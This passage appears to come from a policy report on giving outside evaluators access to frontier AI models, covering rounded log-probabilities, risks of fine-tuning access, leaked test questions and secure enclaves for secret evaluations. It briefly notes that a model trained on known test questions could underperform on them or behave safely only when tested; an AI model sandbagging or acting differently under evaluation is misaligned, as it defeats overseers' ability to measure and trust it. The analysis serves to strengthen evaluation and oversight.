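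Rounding the log-probabilities does less harm. Rounding to one decimal place changes each one by at most 0.05. The weight of a 200-token reply depends on 400 log-probabilities, 200 from each model, so the weight would typically be off by a factor of about 1.8. With two decimal places, the typical error is about 6%.

A better compromise is to give the evaluator only the exact total log-probability of each reply, which is all that importance sampling needs from each model. By Carlini and colleagues' reasoning, finding a model's width takes at least as many values as the width squared, or about 17 million for a width of 4,096. Scoring 500 replies to each of 313 requests takes fewer than 160,000 values. A limit of one million would therefore keep the width hidden while allowing far more values than the test needs.

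### Testing the claim that the risk is small

Charnock and colleagues are more confident in their conclusion about AL2 than in the rest of their paper, where they write that grey-box access "brings more significant security risks" than black-box access and warn that evaluators could misuse or leak what they learn.

The claim holds up well for sampling controls and log-probabilities. Knowing a model's width would help a rival little, distillation doesn't require special access, and developers have sold both kinds of access to ordinary customers.

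The claim is weaker for unfiltered fine-tuning and for detailed results about classifiers. Fine-tuning may add little to a helpful-only version, but this is reassuring only if that version is safe to share. Someone with one stolen password could do serious harm with an unprotected copy of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates as "Critical" for cybersecurity. The risk for a model like that is significant until the controls are in place, but it seems manageable with weights kept on the developer's servers, short-lived accounts, strong login checks and prompt deletion.

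Past incidents don't establish how risky this access is. None of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe involved an evaluator's access to fine-tuning or log-probabilities, but *Frontier AI Auditing* describes such access in January 2026 as highly limited, so there had been few opportunities for anything to go wrong. Both sides also have interests in the matter. Google, which decides how much access evaluators get to its own models, supported the RUSI project. Tlaie co-wrote both papers that argue for deeper access, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

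### Keeping the test questions secret

Evaluators, in turn, worry that the developer could read every prompt they send to its servers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the questions could train its model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them.

Questions can also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of about half of the 31 models it examined. It also cites newer research in which leaked questions raised scores more in larger models. Fine-tuning exposes more of the test, because the evaluator has to upload correct answers as well as questions.

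The simplest protection is a contract that bars the developer from storing or analysing the prompts, as the EU Code does by default. An evaluator can also hold back some questions until the model is released. If the released version does much better on the old questions than on held-back ones of equal difficulty, the old ones may have leaked.

A secure enclave gives stronger protection. It is a part of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so even the company running the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software with a secret key built in at the factory. The developer and the evaluator check this fingerprint to confirm the enclave is running the program they agreed on. They then send in the model and the questions over encrypted connections, and only the agreed results come out.

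Trask and colleagues report the first use of this method to run one organisation's advanced commercial model on another's secret test. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, came from the reserve set of a safety test owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. Staff at AVERI, an independent auditing institute, decrypted and judged the replies. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. A 2024 trial with the UK institute and Anthropic had used only GPT-2 and five rows of biology data.

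The secrecy in the 2026 test still depended partly on trusting Google. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model because some of it was proprietary, but it agreed to go ahead. Google's services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave normally protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker work together against them. In this test, Google was both the cloud company and the developer the evaluators were hiding their questions from.

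Progress has still been fairly quick. In 2025 Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect a model and its test data, but didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. They thought homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, was far from ready for language models. In June 2025 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that secure evaluations of this kind were one to four years away, and said it was unclear how well existing chips would resist attack.

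| Secure evaluation | Status |
|---|---|
| Secret prompts on a small commercial model, using one chip | Built and tested in 2026 |
| Secret prompts on the largest models, using many chips | Planned by Trask and colleagues |
| Access to a model's internal signals without exposing its weights | Designed but not built |
| Secret fine-tuning data | Not part of the 2026 test |

The design for internal signals comes from a 2026 proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*. The design combines enclaves with a standard interface for reading a model's internal computations and a checkpoint that limits how much information can leave. The proposal describes the hardware as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested. The next step would be a pilot facility. RUSI recommends secure enclaves, among other controls, but does not offer a design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus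 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes a gap between the secure systems that are possible and those in use.

The main obstacle may be preparation rather than hardware. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from encryption at under 5%, and say that legal agreements and code reviews now take the most effort. An evaluator with 20 business days would have to do this work before the model arrives.

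An enclave could eventually remove the need to round log-probabilities. The evaluator's program could use the exact values inside the enclave and release only the estimated rate of harmful replies. But someone has to read the harmful replies that carry the most weight, because one mistake by the judge can ruin the estimate. The two sides would need to agree in advance to release those replies from the enclave.
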